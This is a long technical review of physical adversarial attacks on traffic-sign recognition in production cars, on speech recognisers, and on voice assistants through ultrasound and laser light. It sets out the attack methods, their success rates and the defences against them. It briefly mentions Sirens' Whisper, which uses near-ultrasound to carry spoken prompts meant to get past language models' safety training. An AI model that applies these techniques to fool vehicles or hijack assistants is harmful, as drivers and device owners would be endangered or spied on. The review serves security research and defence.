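| Stickers for detectors (2018) | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
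| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in every run. The other two, the 2018 stickers computed on Faster R-CNN and the 2019 attack computed on YOLO v5, each hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

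Success on research models is a poor predictor of success on a particular car. The attack with the best published record never worked, although its designers had reported success against a commercial car, and the one with the worst record hid a stop sign every time in one combination. Results also differed widely between cars, which the overall rate does not show. That rate is reassuring for the owners of three of the cars, but two of the six patterns tried on car 2's stop-sign function worked in every run. An attacker with access to such a car could try patterns until one worked.

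Three runs are too few to give a precise success rate for any one combination. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The researchers needed more than two hours to test each car. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the daylight would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

### Cars that remember a detected sign

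Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' software stored detected signs, a possibility earlier studies had not considered. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign even after 60 seconds. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot, and a speed limit appeared as the car passed it. Car 1 did not retain the sign in any trial.

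The researchers call this spatial memorization because the car drops the sign from memory when it passes a certain place, not after a fixed time. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for no more than about three seconds.

Memory makes a hiding attack harder and an appearing attack easier. Suppose the car has m separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds with probability f at each one. If the chances are independent, then

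probability of hiding the sign throughout = fᵐ,

probability of registering a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

If a detector has ten chances to spot a sign, a pattern that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time at each chance hides it throughout only 35 per cent of approaches (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign that the detector reports 10 per cent of the time at each chance is registered at least once in 65 per cent of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Earlier studies usually averaged results over all frames, which would rate the first attack at 90 per cent and the second at 10.

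The number of chances depends on the distance d over which the car can detect the sign, the car's speed v, and the shortest sighting t that it will store:

m = d / (v × t).

At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.2 seconds. That gives it about two chances to detect the sign if it needs to see it for one second each time, and about eleven if a fifth of a second is enough. The experiments show only that one second is sufficient. Wang and colleagues use two to five chances in their worked example. With five chances and a 50 per cent success rate for the attack at each, a hiding attack succeeds in 3 per cent of approaches and an appearing attack in 97 per cent.

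They then printed the three hiding attacks for stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and recalculated their success. Because t was unknown, they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The table shows each attack's results against the type of model it was designed for.

| Attack | Average success over all distances | Estimated success over the whole approach |
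|---|---|---|
| Stickers for detectors (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Against six other detectors, the average fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent. *Seeing isn't Believing* also includes an appearing attack. Averaged over frames on the original model, it looked about a third as effective as the hiding attack. Over a whole approach, the estimate for it rose to 87.6 per cent on that model and 64.2 per cent on the others.

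These estimates make memory a plausible reason for the low success rate on the cars, but it cannot be the only one. None of the attacks fooled Car 1, which had no such memory, and the car that two attacks fooled did have it. The cars' detectors may also differ too much from the surrogates for the attacks to transfer.

The assumption of independent chances is also doubtful. Successive frames show nearly the same picture, so a pattern that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The formula would then underestimate the success of hiding attacks and overestimate that of appearing attacks. In the car tests, every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three, which suggests that the outcome depended more on the combination of pattern and car than on chance differences between frames.

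#### Speed, timing and the choice of cars

The low speed made the attacks harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. At 5 mph, a car that remembers signs therefore has about six times as many chances to detect a sign that an attack is trying to hide. Some patterns that failed in the car park might work at normal speed, although motion and vibration could weaken them.

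The definition of success was also strict for the attacker, because an attack counted as a failure even if the stop sign appeared on the display only at the last moment. In the outdoor filming, the 2018 stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A driver travelling at 30 mph who is first warned 10 metres from the sign has about three-quarters of a second to respond, so the warning would come too late to be much use.

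Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by the five brands on their list, including the one they did not test, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand. They did not test the cars against appearing attacks or attacks that change one sign into another. Map data cannot explain the failures, because the signs were on the roof only for the tests and would not have been on any map. On public roads, a car that uses a map might still learn of a hidden sign from it. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the makers.

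### Less conspicuous patterns and fake signs

Some recent designs try to make the pattern harder for people to notice. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put it in a narrow ring around the edge of a sign and leave the number or symbol in the middle uncovered, since that is where drivers look. A network generates the ring and matches its colour and texture to the sign. The researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The patterns fooled the classifier they were designed for in 78.3 per cent of the photographs, and three other classifiers in 43 to 52 per cent. All four classifiers labelled the unaltered prints correctly.

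They did not test the patterns on a vehicle, and they cropped the photographs to the sign before classifying them, as in the original sticker experiment. Success declined with distance even over this short range.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their patterns on vehicles in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Two members of the group had also worked on the four-car study. Their appearing attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or a logo to people but that a car detects as a traffic sign. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt without touching a real sign.

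The program adjusts the picture while the generator produces it. One part of the loss rewards pictures that the detector YOLO v5 classifies as the chosen sign, and another uses CLIP to steer the picture away from obvious features of the real sign. When the researchers removed the first part, the success rate fell below 1 per cent. Without the second, the attack still worked, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP". A person could also recognise the sign in such a picture, which makes it closer to a forged sign than an adversarial example.

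The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm across and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. YOLO v5 detected the fake stop sign in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine and 47.8 per cent at night. For a fake 5 km/h speed limit, the rate was above 96 per cent in all conditions.

They then drove two production cars from different unnamed makers past the posters, ten times in each arrangement. Some posters stood directly ahead and others to the side. After each run, they moved the car away until its memory had cleared. The display showed the fake sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing, in 97 per cent of the runs.

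This fits the prediction that it is easier to make a car register a fake sign than to hide a real one from it. It does not test the prediction directly, because the patterns came from a new method and the cars may have differed from those in the earlier study. Two vehicles is also a small sample.

The posters were more conspicuous than the street-art comparison suggests. Of 121 people who judged the images, 21 per cent thought the DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a picture of a genuine sign. But only 41 per cent thought the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life.

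On the production vehicles, Ma and colleagues measured only what appeared on the display. They tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where a car stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten runs. Three earlier patterns never made it stop. They attribute the difference mainly to the simulated car detecting DiffSign from much further away, which gave it time to respond.

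## Recordings altered so that a machine hears different words

An attacker who plays a voice command aloud near a phone risks alerting its owner. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues tested whether phones would obey sounds that people could not understand. An attacker could play such sounds over a loudspeaker at an event or put them in the soundtrack of a popular video. A phone that obeyed them might open a malicious web page or post its owner's location.

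### Commands garbled until listeners cannot follow them

The attack exploits the way a recogniser condenses sound. For each slice of about 20 milliseconds, most recognisers of the time computed a short list of numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which capture the dominant frequencies and omit other detail. Carlini and colleagues computed these numbers for an ordinary command, turned them back into sound and added noise. The result keeps what the recogniser uses but loses much of what helps a person follow speech. An outside attacker does not know the recogniser's exact settings, so the researchers adjusted four settings by trial and error until the recogniser recognised the command and they thought a person would not.

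The researchers played the commands in a conference room, about three metres from an Android phone and an iPhone that both used Google's speech recogniser. They added background noise recorded in places such as a casino and a shopping mall. To test whether people could understand the commands, they paid online workers to transcribe them, then judged whether each transcription had the same meaning as the command.

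| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | Listeners, normal | Listeners, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK Google | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Turn on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call 911 | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" worked as intended. Garbling "Call 911" made the phones worse at recognising it, but listeners understood it slightly better than before. The researchers had thought this version unintelligible, and suggest that Americans may recognise such a familiar phrase from very little of the sound. Each phone figure comes from only 40 trials. The listeners had an easier task than a phone's owner would have, because they knew the recordings contained speech, could replay them and earned a bonus for correct answers. The phones stopped responding when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away.

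The researchers used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser, to make commands that almost nobody understood. Sphinx represents each phoneme, or unit of speech sound, as a short series of states. It is much less sensitive than people to how long a phoneme lasts, so the attack searched for sounds that would take Sphinx through the right states in about four slices of audio per phoneme, where normal speech might use a dozen.

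Sphinx could transcribe the resulting files directly, but not after a loudspeaker had played them. The researchers therefore played and recorded each candidate sound during the search and corrected for the difference. One command, "okay google, take a picture", took 32 hours to make. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 attempts from half a metre away, in a room with almost no background noise. Only 1 of 377 transcriptions by listeners had the right meaning, compared with 74 per cent for normal speech. When the researchers put a garbled command between two spoken ones, only 24 per cent of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most people seem to have taken it for noise.

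### A chosen phrase in an ordinary recording

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, slightly changed existing recordings so that a person would hear the original words while the recogniser transcribed a phrase the attacker chose. This avoided the bursts of noise that can make people suspicious. An earlier attack, Houdini, had produced a chosen transcription only when the phrase sounded like the original, and its designers thought targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images.

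Unlike an image classifier, a speech recogniser can output any sentence, and Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if every character was right. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that divides each second of sound into 50 frames and, for each frame, gives a probability to every letter, to a space and to a blank symbol (–). The program turns a sequence of symbols into text by merging adjacent repeats and then deleting the blanks, so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb".

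Many sequences therefore give the same text. Over three frames, five sequences spell "no": "n n o", "n o o", "n – o", "– n o" and "n o –". Over the 50 frames in one second of sound, 270,725 sequences spell it. Each sequence is called an alignment because it fixes which frames belong to which letter. An attacker who chose an alignment in advance might force a letter into a frame where it needs a large change to the recording, when a slightly later frame would need a smaller one.

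The usual training loss for such networks, connectionist temporal classification or CTC, avoids that choice. It adds up the probabilities of all the alignments. If yᵢ(s) is the probability of symbol s in frame i, and π is an alignment of the phrase p, then

Pr(p) = Σ over alignments π of [ Π over frames i of yᵢ(πᵢ) ],

CTC loss = −log Pr(p).

The sum has a vast number of terms, but a standard technique computes it without listing them. The attacker calculates the gradient of this loss with respect to the sound, working back through the network and the frequency calculation for all the frames at once.

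To limit how loud the change may be, Carlini and Wagner compared its peak with the peak of the recording x:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀( largest value in δ ÷ largest value in x ), taking sizes without their signs.

This is the L-infinity norm on a logarithmic scale, measured relative to the recording. At −20 dB, the peak of the change is a tenth of the recording's peak, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. For a target phrase t, the attack then solves

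minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × CTC loss(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ.

The constant c sets how much reaching the phrase counts relative to keeping the change small. Each time the program finds a solution, it lowers the limit τ and searches again, until it cannot find a quieter one.

The researchers took 100 recordings of speech and chose ten wrong phrases at random for each. The attack succeeded every time, with an average distortion of −31 dB, meaning that the peak of the added sound was about 3 per cent of the recording's peak. For 95 per cent of the examples, the distortion was between −15 and −45 dB, or 18 to 0.6 per cent of the recording's peak. Each additional character in the target phrase made the added sound about 0.1 dB louder. Producing one example took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

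A second version of the attack kept the alignment found by the first and stopped altering the audio to strengthen letters that were already right. It lowered the average distortion to −38 dB, but worked reliably only when DeepSpeech used its simplest method of choosing the text. With the more thorough beam search, which keeps several possible transcriptions in play, the output was often closer to the target phrase than to the original but didn't match it.

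The attack also made DeepSpeech transcribe speech in clips of classical music, with changes to the audio averaging −20 dB. Making it transcribe nothing was easier than making it transcribe a phrase, and took a change below −45 dB. The fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon, could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen phrase. When it was used, the loss fell at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the frequency calculation and the many repeated layers, which make the recogniser far from linear.

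The attack was white-box, and the researchers fed the altered files directly to the model. The attack failed when they played the recordings through a loudspeaker or added a little random noise to the files.

#### How audible the changes are

Carlini and Wagner published their recordings for readers to judge but ran no listening test. Their decibel measure compares only the peak of the added noise with the peak of the original recording, so noise at −31 dB might be easy to hear in a pause between words. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, say that listeners could hear the noise in many cases.

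People can still understand the original words in altered recordings. Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, asked people to transcribe recordings altered with Carlini and Wagner's method. The listeners' word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) was 7 per cent for the originals and 10 per cent for the altered recordings, while DeepSpeech's rose from 13 to 49 per cent. The human figures are weak evidence, because each of the seven listeners heard only one type of recording, so each figure seems to come from one person. DeepSpeech's 49 per cent is also low for a targeted attack, since nearly all the words would have been wrong if it had transcribed an unrelated phrase every time.

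### Songs, masked noise and loudspeakers

Later groups tried to make the changes harder to hear and to make them work when played over the air. Music suits both aims, because people expect complex sound from it and often play it aloud. CommanderSong (2018) embedded commands in songs. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, reports that these songs worked through a loudspeaker from about 1.5 metres away. The attack was still white-box and targeted Kaldi, an open-source recogniser.

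Two other attacks in the survey also worked when the recordings were played through the air. One, by Yakura and Sakuma, needed full knowledge of the model and 18 hours of computing for each recording, and worked from half a metre. The other, Devil's Whisper, worked against commercial recognisers without access to their parameters. It needed about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours, and worked from up to two metres. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that such attacks have a short range, fail easily in background noise and may require access to the victim's own audio equipment.

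A change can also be made less audible by hiding it under louder sounds that are close to it in frequency and time, an effect called masking. A decibel limit on the peak allows the same amount of change at every moment, whereas a masking limit allows more noise under a loud vowel and hardly any in a silence. Schönherr and colleagues (2018) used masking to attack Kaldi, again with direct access to the model and with files fed straight to it.

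Qin and colleagues (2019) applied it in two stages, which Markert and colleagues describe. The first is Carlini and Wagner's attack. The second starts from that result and minimises

loss for the target phrase + α × audible part of the change,

where a higher α puts more weight on hiding the noise. To prepare the recordings for playback, the group also simulated the echoes of different rooms, much as the designers of the 3D-printed turtle simulated viewpoints. The recordings still worked in other simulated rooms. A similar attack went on to succeed in real rooms, and its designers concluded that the attacker did not need to know the room.

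Markert and colleagues tested both stages on a later version of DeepSpeech, in English and German, without the room simulation. In the four main experiments, each with 40 examples, the attacks succeeded 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Masking reduced success only slightly, with the lowest rate falling from 97.5 to 95 per cent. Inserting a single negation, which could cancel a spoken command, worked every time in both languages.

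Fooling the German system generally took fewer steps, but the noise was often harder to hide. The system was trained on far less data and had about twice the word error rate on ordinary speech, so the differences may reflect the quality of the model as much as the language.

### Poor transfer between recognisers

To attack a commercial voice assistant, an attacker would usually have to craft a recording on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the assistant, as with attacks on commercial image models. Abdullah and colleagues tested whether targeted recordings transfer under conditions that should favour the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting values. They took 98 recordings that all nine transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's method to target 11 phrases, such as "open the door".

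The attack produced 17,243 adversarial recordings, some with faint changes and others with much louder ones. None made another copy of the model output the target phrase or even rank it among its ten most probable transcriptions. The researchers then trained another set of models from identical starting values, and again no recording made to fool one model worked on another. A different attack, which kept altering each recording until the surrogate model was highly confident, produced at least 239,968 more recordings, and none of those worked on other models either.

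Some recordings did transfer when the target was very close to the original. For each recording, the researchers tried the second most probable transcription as the target. For "Mary had a little lamb", this might be "Mary belittled a lamb".

| Target | Transfer with low distortion | Transfer with high distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Second most probable transcription | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most probable transcription | 3.0% | 31% |

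Larger changes transferred better, as they had between handwriting recognisers in 2013. A phrase like "open the door" differs much more from the original words than "Mary belittled a lamb" does, so for the attack to transfer, both models have to make the same, larger error.

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of attacks between speech models mainly to graphics processors, which introduce small random differences during training and so give even identically prepared models different decision boundaries. This cannot be the whole explanation, because image classifiers are trained on the same hardware and adversarial images often transfer between them. The length of the output probably matters more, since an exact match requires the second model to make the same mistake for every character in the phrase, whereas an image attack needs only one wrong label.

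The experiment used one type of recogniser, and its conclusion concerns gradient-based attacks. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, also found limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a transformer, a newer design. CommanderSong is a partial exception. Its songs transferred from Kaldi to iFlytek, a commercial recogniser, but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek had adapted a public Kaldi model, which would have given the two systems similar decision boundaries. They call CommanderSong the only attack of its kind to have shown transfer, although their table also lists Devil's Whisper as having done so.

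Attacks on the early processing steps depend much less on the model, because many recognisers condense sound in similar ways. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) returned to commands that sound like noise, to avoid relying on a known model or on particular microphones and loudspeakers. According to the 2020 survey, this attack needs about ten queries and a few seconds per command, and its designers tested it on 12 systems. Another attack of this type, Kenansville, works over telephone lines and can spoil an automatic transcript of a call, but the attacker cannot choose the replacement words. Ultrasonic commands also exploit an early step, the microphone.

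### Whisper and models adapted from it

The situation suspected at iFlytek is now common. Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper, which means training it further on their own recordings. They keep the resulting model private and assume this protects it. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with attacks computed only on the public model.

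They used two versions of Whisper and two other public recognisers, wav2vec2-large and MMS-1B, fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attack takes repeated gradient steps that raise the public model's loss on the correct transcript. It limits the change to any value in the recording to

√( P(x) ÷ 10²·⁷ ) ≈ 0.045 √P(x),

where P(x) is the recording's average power. No value may therefore change by more than about 4.5 per cent of the recording's typical level. The researchers call the changes nearly imperceptible. (The limit corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB. Carlini and Wagner's decibel figures compare peaks, so the two are not on the same scale.)

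On average, the attack raised the private models' word error rate from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent without querying them. Even models trained on up to 1,000 hours of additional recordings remained vulnerable.

This is consistent with the failure of 17,243 recordings to transfer. Those recordings had to make a separately trained model produce one exact phrase. Nafez and colleagues counted any wrong words as a success, and their private models started from the parameters the attacker knew. An attacker could use their method to ruin the transcript of a meeting or stop a car's voice controls from working, but not to make the car obey a hidden command.

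Some recent assistants respond directly to speech without first transcribing it. An attack on one of these would not need to reproduce a phrase character by character, since any sound that led to the wanted reply or action would work. The results for DeepSpeech are therefore a poor guide to how readily targeted attacks would transfer between such models.

### Defences designed for sound

One defence is to degrade the recording slightly. People and good recognisers can tolerate a little damage, but it may destroy a carefully computed change. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues tried this in 2016 by deleting randomly chosen values from each sound file. Before filtering, Google's recogniser correctly transcribed 41.7 per cent of their garbled sentences. Keeping 92 per cent of the values reduced this to 26.6 per cent, while accuracy on normal speech dropped by about 1 per cent. Keeping 80 per cent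 reduced recognition of the garbled sentences to 7.5 per cent, but accuracy on normal speech dropped by more than 14 per cent. The researchers did not test commands designed to survive the filter, and acknowledged that an attacker might be able to make them.

Carlini and Wagner showed how an attacker can adapt to two other forms of degradation. To make the altered recordings survive random noise, they used expectation over transformation, with added noise in place of changes in viewpoint, which made the change about 10 dB louder. MP3 compression has no usable gradient because it rounds values off, so they computed each step as if compression left the sound unchanged. Individual steps were often wrong, but together they produced recordings that still worked after compression. The change was about 15 dB louder than in their original attack, and so easier to hear. Added to the original average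 of −31 dB, this increase would bring the peak of the change to roughly 16 per cent of the recording's peak.

Another defence is a consistency check, in which the defender transcribes part of a recording separately and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. The two usually agree for ordinary speech, but an attack computed for the whole recording may fail when the recogniser processes only the first half. Abdullah and colleagues rate a check of this type, by Yang and colleagues, as effective only against attackers who do not know about it. An attacker who knows about the check can include the shorter pieces in the loss when computing the attack.

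Rebuilding the speech did better in an adaptive test. Żelasko and colleagues passed each recording through a vocoder, a program that generates a new sound wave from a condensed description of the speech. Even when they attacked the vocoder and the recogniser together, the output still differed from the attacker's phrase in many places. They also found that adding random noise, a defence called randomised smoothing, made the recogniser significantly more robust.

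Nafez and colleagues report that such processing often fails against attacks developed on a public base model and can make ordinary transcription worse. They instead change how a private model is fine-tuned from the public one. Their method trains the private model on adversarial recordings made against the public model, and penalises it when its internal representation of an altered recording moves away from the public model's representation of the clean one. The full method reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6 to 27.8 per cent.

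An attacker who knows about this defence can fine-tune a surrogate in the same way and use it to compute the attack. The two measures gave only limited protection against such an attacker, so the researchers added a third set of training examples, computed from the gradients of the private and public models together. This considerably improved protection against the informed attacker but somewhat weakened it against the simpler attack.

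Other defences check whether a command came from a person. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues trained a classifier that caught 99.8 per cent of their garbled commands and wrongly rejected 0.2 per cent of normal ones. It caught only 69 per cent of the commands made with full knowledge of Sphinx, which were not in its training data. They also considered making the user solve a spoken puzzle before the phone acts, but Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of the puzzles from one popular service and more than half from another.

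A third approach is to detect that a sound came from a loudspeaker, regardless of its content. Abdullah and colleagues consider most such detectors weak because they either rely on machine-learning models that an attacker can also fool or work only at very short range. They make an exception for a detector by Blue and colleagues, which works from up to five metres away and resists attackers who know how it works. It does not protect a service that accepts audio files.

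## Voice commands sent by ultrasound and by laser

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent voice commands that people cannot hear, unlike garbled commands, which a phone's owner may hear and wonder about. They shifted recorded speech to frequencies above 20 kHz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing, and played it to phones, smart speakers and a car, most of which carried out the commands.

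Ultrasonic commands pass through the microphone's membrane and amplifier, neither of which is perfectly linear, before they reach the low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies and should block them.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

In an ideal microphone, the voltage is proportional to the sound pressure. Zhang and colleagues model a real one by adding a second term. If s is the incoming sound, the output is

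A s + B s².

A is the ordinary amplification. B is much smaller, so the squared term hardly matters for normal speech. But doubling the amplitude of the sound doubles A s and quadruples B s², so with powerful ultrasound the squared term becomes strong enough to use.

The attacker starts with a recorded command, m, and a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f, called the carrier. The command varies the strength of the carrier, as speech does in AM radio:

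s = (1 + m) cos(2πft).

Since cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x, squaring this gives

s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² cos(4πft).

The last part lies around twice the carrier frequency. The filter removes it, along with A s, which is still ultrasonic. This leaves

(B/2)(1 + 2m + m²).

The 1 is a constant voltage and carries no sound. The 2m is the command, back at its original frequencies. The m² is a weaker distortion that usually doesn't prevent recognition.

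Suppose the command is a single 2 kHz tone and the carrier is at 25 kHz. Multiplying two tones produces their sum and difference frequencies, so the sound in the air is

cos(25 kHz) + ½ cos(23 kHz) + ½ cos(27 kHz),

where cos(25 kHz) stands for a tone at that frequency. None of this is audible. When the microphone squares the sound, the 25 kHz tone combines with each of its neighbours to produce 2 kHz, and the two neighbours combine with each other to produce 4 kHz. The sums of the frequencies lie between 46 and 54 kHz, where the filter removes them. The output is then

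(B/2)(1.5 + 2 cos(2 kHz) + ½ cos(4 kHz)).

The 2 kHz tone has returned, with a trace at 4 kHz that has a quarter of its amplitude.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect with a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier, which produced a 2 kHz signal in both common types of microphone they measured. Speech is harder because it mixes many tones, and their products overlap. The researchers therefore recorded the word "Hey" on a phone, once from an ordinary loudspeaker and once by ultrasound, and scored how far each recording differed from the original. Recognisers can usually cope with a score below 8. The audible version scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic one 7.6, just within that range.

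### Tests on phones, speakers and a car

The researchers tested seven recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana, on 16 models of device. They checked separately whether ultrasound could wake a device and whether it could give a command after someone had woken the device by hand. A trial counted as a success only if the recogniser got every word right. Nearly all the tests took place in a laboratory with moderate background noise, and the ultrasonic speaker pointed straight at the device's microphone. The table gives the greatest distances for some of the devices.

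| Device | Recogniser | Command | Wake phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | In-car system | 10 cm | Not tested |
| iPhone 6s | Siri | 4 cm | 12 cm |
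| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | Failed | 2 cm |

Only six of the 16 models accepted commands from more than half a metre away. The iPhones all ran Siri, so most of the variation between them probably comes from their microphones and circuits. The recogniser also had some effect. On the same iPhone SE, Siri accepted commands from 30 cm and Google Chrome's voice search from 16 cm.

The researchers used these commands to start a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switch a phone to airplane mode and change the navigation in the Audi. An attacker could listen to a room through a silent call or open a malicious website. The phone may still light up or answer aloud, but further commands can dim the screen and lower the volume.

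Background noise made longer commands unreliable. On an Apple Watch, "Turn on airplane mode" worked every time in office noise, 80 per cent of the time in café noise and 30 per cent in street noise. The shorter command "Hey Siri" still worked 90 per cent of the time in street noise. Language made little difference. Across English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish, the average success rates for three commands were between 96 and 100 per cent.

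Song and Mittal reported a longer range with a similar method in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017). An Android phone three metres away obeyed all 50 of their commands, and an Amazon Echo two metres away obeyed 40 of 50. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone. A more powerful speaker increased the range, but it also increases the risk that someone will hear the attack. Roy, Shen and colleagues later reported that Song and Mittal's attack was partly audible.

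### Attacks from further away

A loudspeaker has a membrane and an amplifier too, so its output also contains a squared term. At high power, the speaker itself turns some of the ultrasound back into speech, so people nearby can hear the command. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in another paper called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, avoided this by dividing the signal among 61 small speakers.

If one speaker plays only the carrier and another plays only the shifted speech, neither produces the term 2m, which comes from multiplying the two signals. That happens only in the victim's microphone, where the sounds meet. The second speaker still produces an audible m², so Roy and colleagues also split the speech into narrow frequency bands and gave each band to a different group of speakers. The sound that each group leaks then lies mostly below 50 Hz, where human hearing is poor. A program chose the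 bands so that the total leakage stayed below the threshold of hearing.

An Amazon Echo responded to half of the wake phrases at about 7.3 metres (24 feet), and phones responded from up to 9 metres. The researchers also attacked devices from outside a house with open windows, but closed doors and windows stopped the attack. They thought more power might overcome such barriers but did not test this.

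Ultrasound travels well through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) attached a small vibrating disc to the underside of a table and sent commands through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and through three of four table materials (metal, glass and medium-density fibreboard). On a metal table it worked from about 9 metres away, the length of the longest table they could find. The phone could face any direction, and other objects on the table did not interfere.

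Yan and colleagues also hid a microphone under the table so they could hold a conversation with the assistant. Their first command turned the volume down so far that people would be unlikely to notice the replies, but the microphone could still record them. In demonstrations, the assistant read out a passcode from a text message and placed a call in which a synthetic voice spoke in place of the phone's owner. The attacker needs access to the table beforehand, and an imitation of the owner's voice if the phone checks who is speaking.

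All these attacks need special speakers. NUIT (2023) instead uses frequencies close to the limit of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can play, as *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) explains. Zhang and colleagues had rejected carriers just below 20 kHz because children can hear them and the microphone's filter lets them through, which distorts the command. With ordinary speakers, an attacker may not need to bring any equipment into the room. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested hiding commands in an online video that the victim's own device would play. *Sirens' Whisper* uses near-ultrasound to carry longer spoken prompts, meant to get past the safety training of language models that accept speech.

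When a command travels through a solid, its different frequencies move at different speeds, which smears the command over time. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, correct for this by adapting each command to the distance and the material. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) relies on the same squared term, but makes the equipment portable by using materials engineered to control sound.

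### Laser light on a microphone

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) used a laser instead of sound. They varied the beam's brightness in step with a recorded command and pointed it at the small hole above a device's microphone. The microphone produced the same kind of signal as it would for speech.

To find out why, the researchers opened a microphone and lit its parts one at a time. The strongest signal came from the chip that converts the membrane's movement into a voltage. Light creates small currents in a semiconductor, and the chip treats them as a signal from the membrane. When they covered the chip with opaque resin, light on it no longer had any effect, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. The researchers suspect that light also makes the membrane vibrate.

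The researchers tested 17 devices that used Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal. They counted a device as vulnerable at a distance only if it correctly recognised each of four commands three times in a row. They used only three commands for the Portal assistant because it could not recognise the word "laser". All 17 devices were vulnerable at some distance. With a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's, a Google Home and an Echo Plus were vulnerable from 110 metres, the full length of the corridor. With a stronger beam, 11 of the devices were vulnerable from the end of a 50-metre corridor, while phones and a tablet were vulnerable only from 5 to 20 metres.

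The success rate could drop suddenly with distance. A Google Home Mini carried out 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

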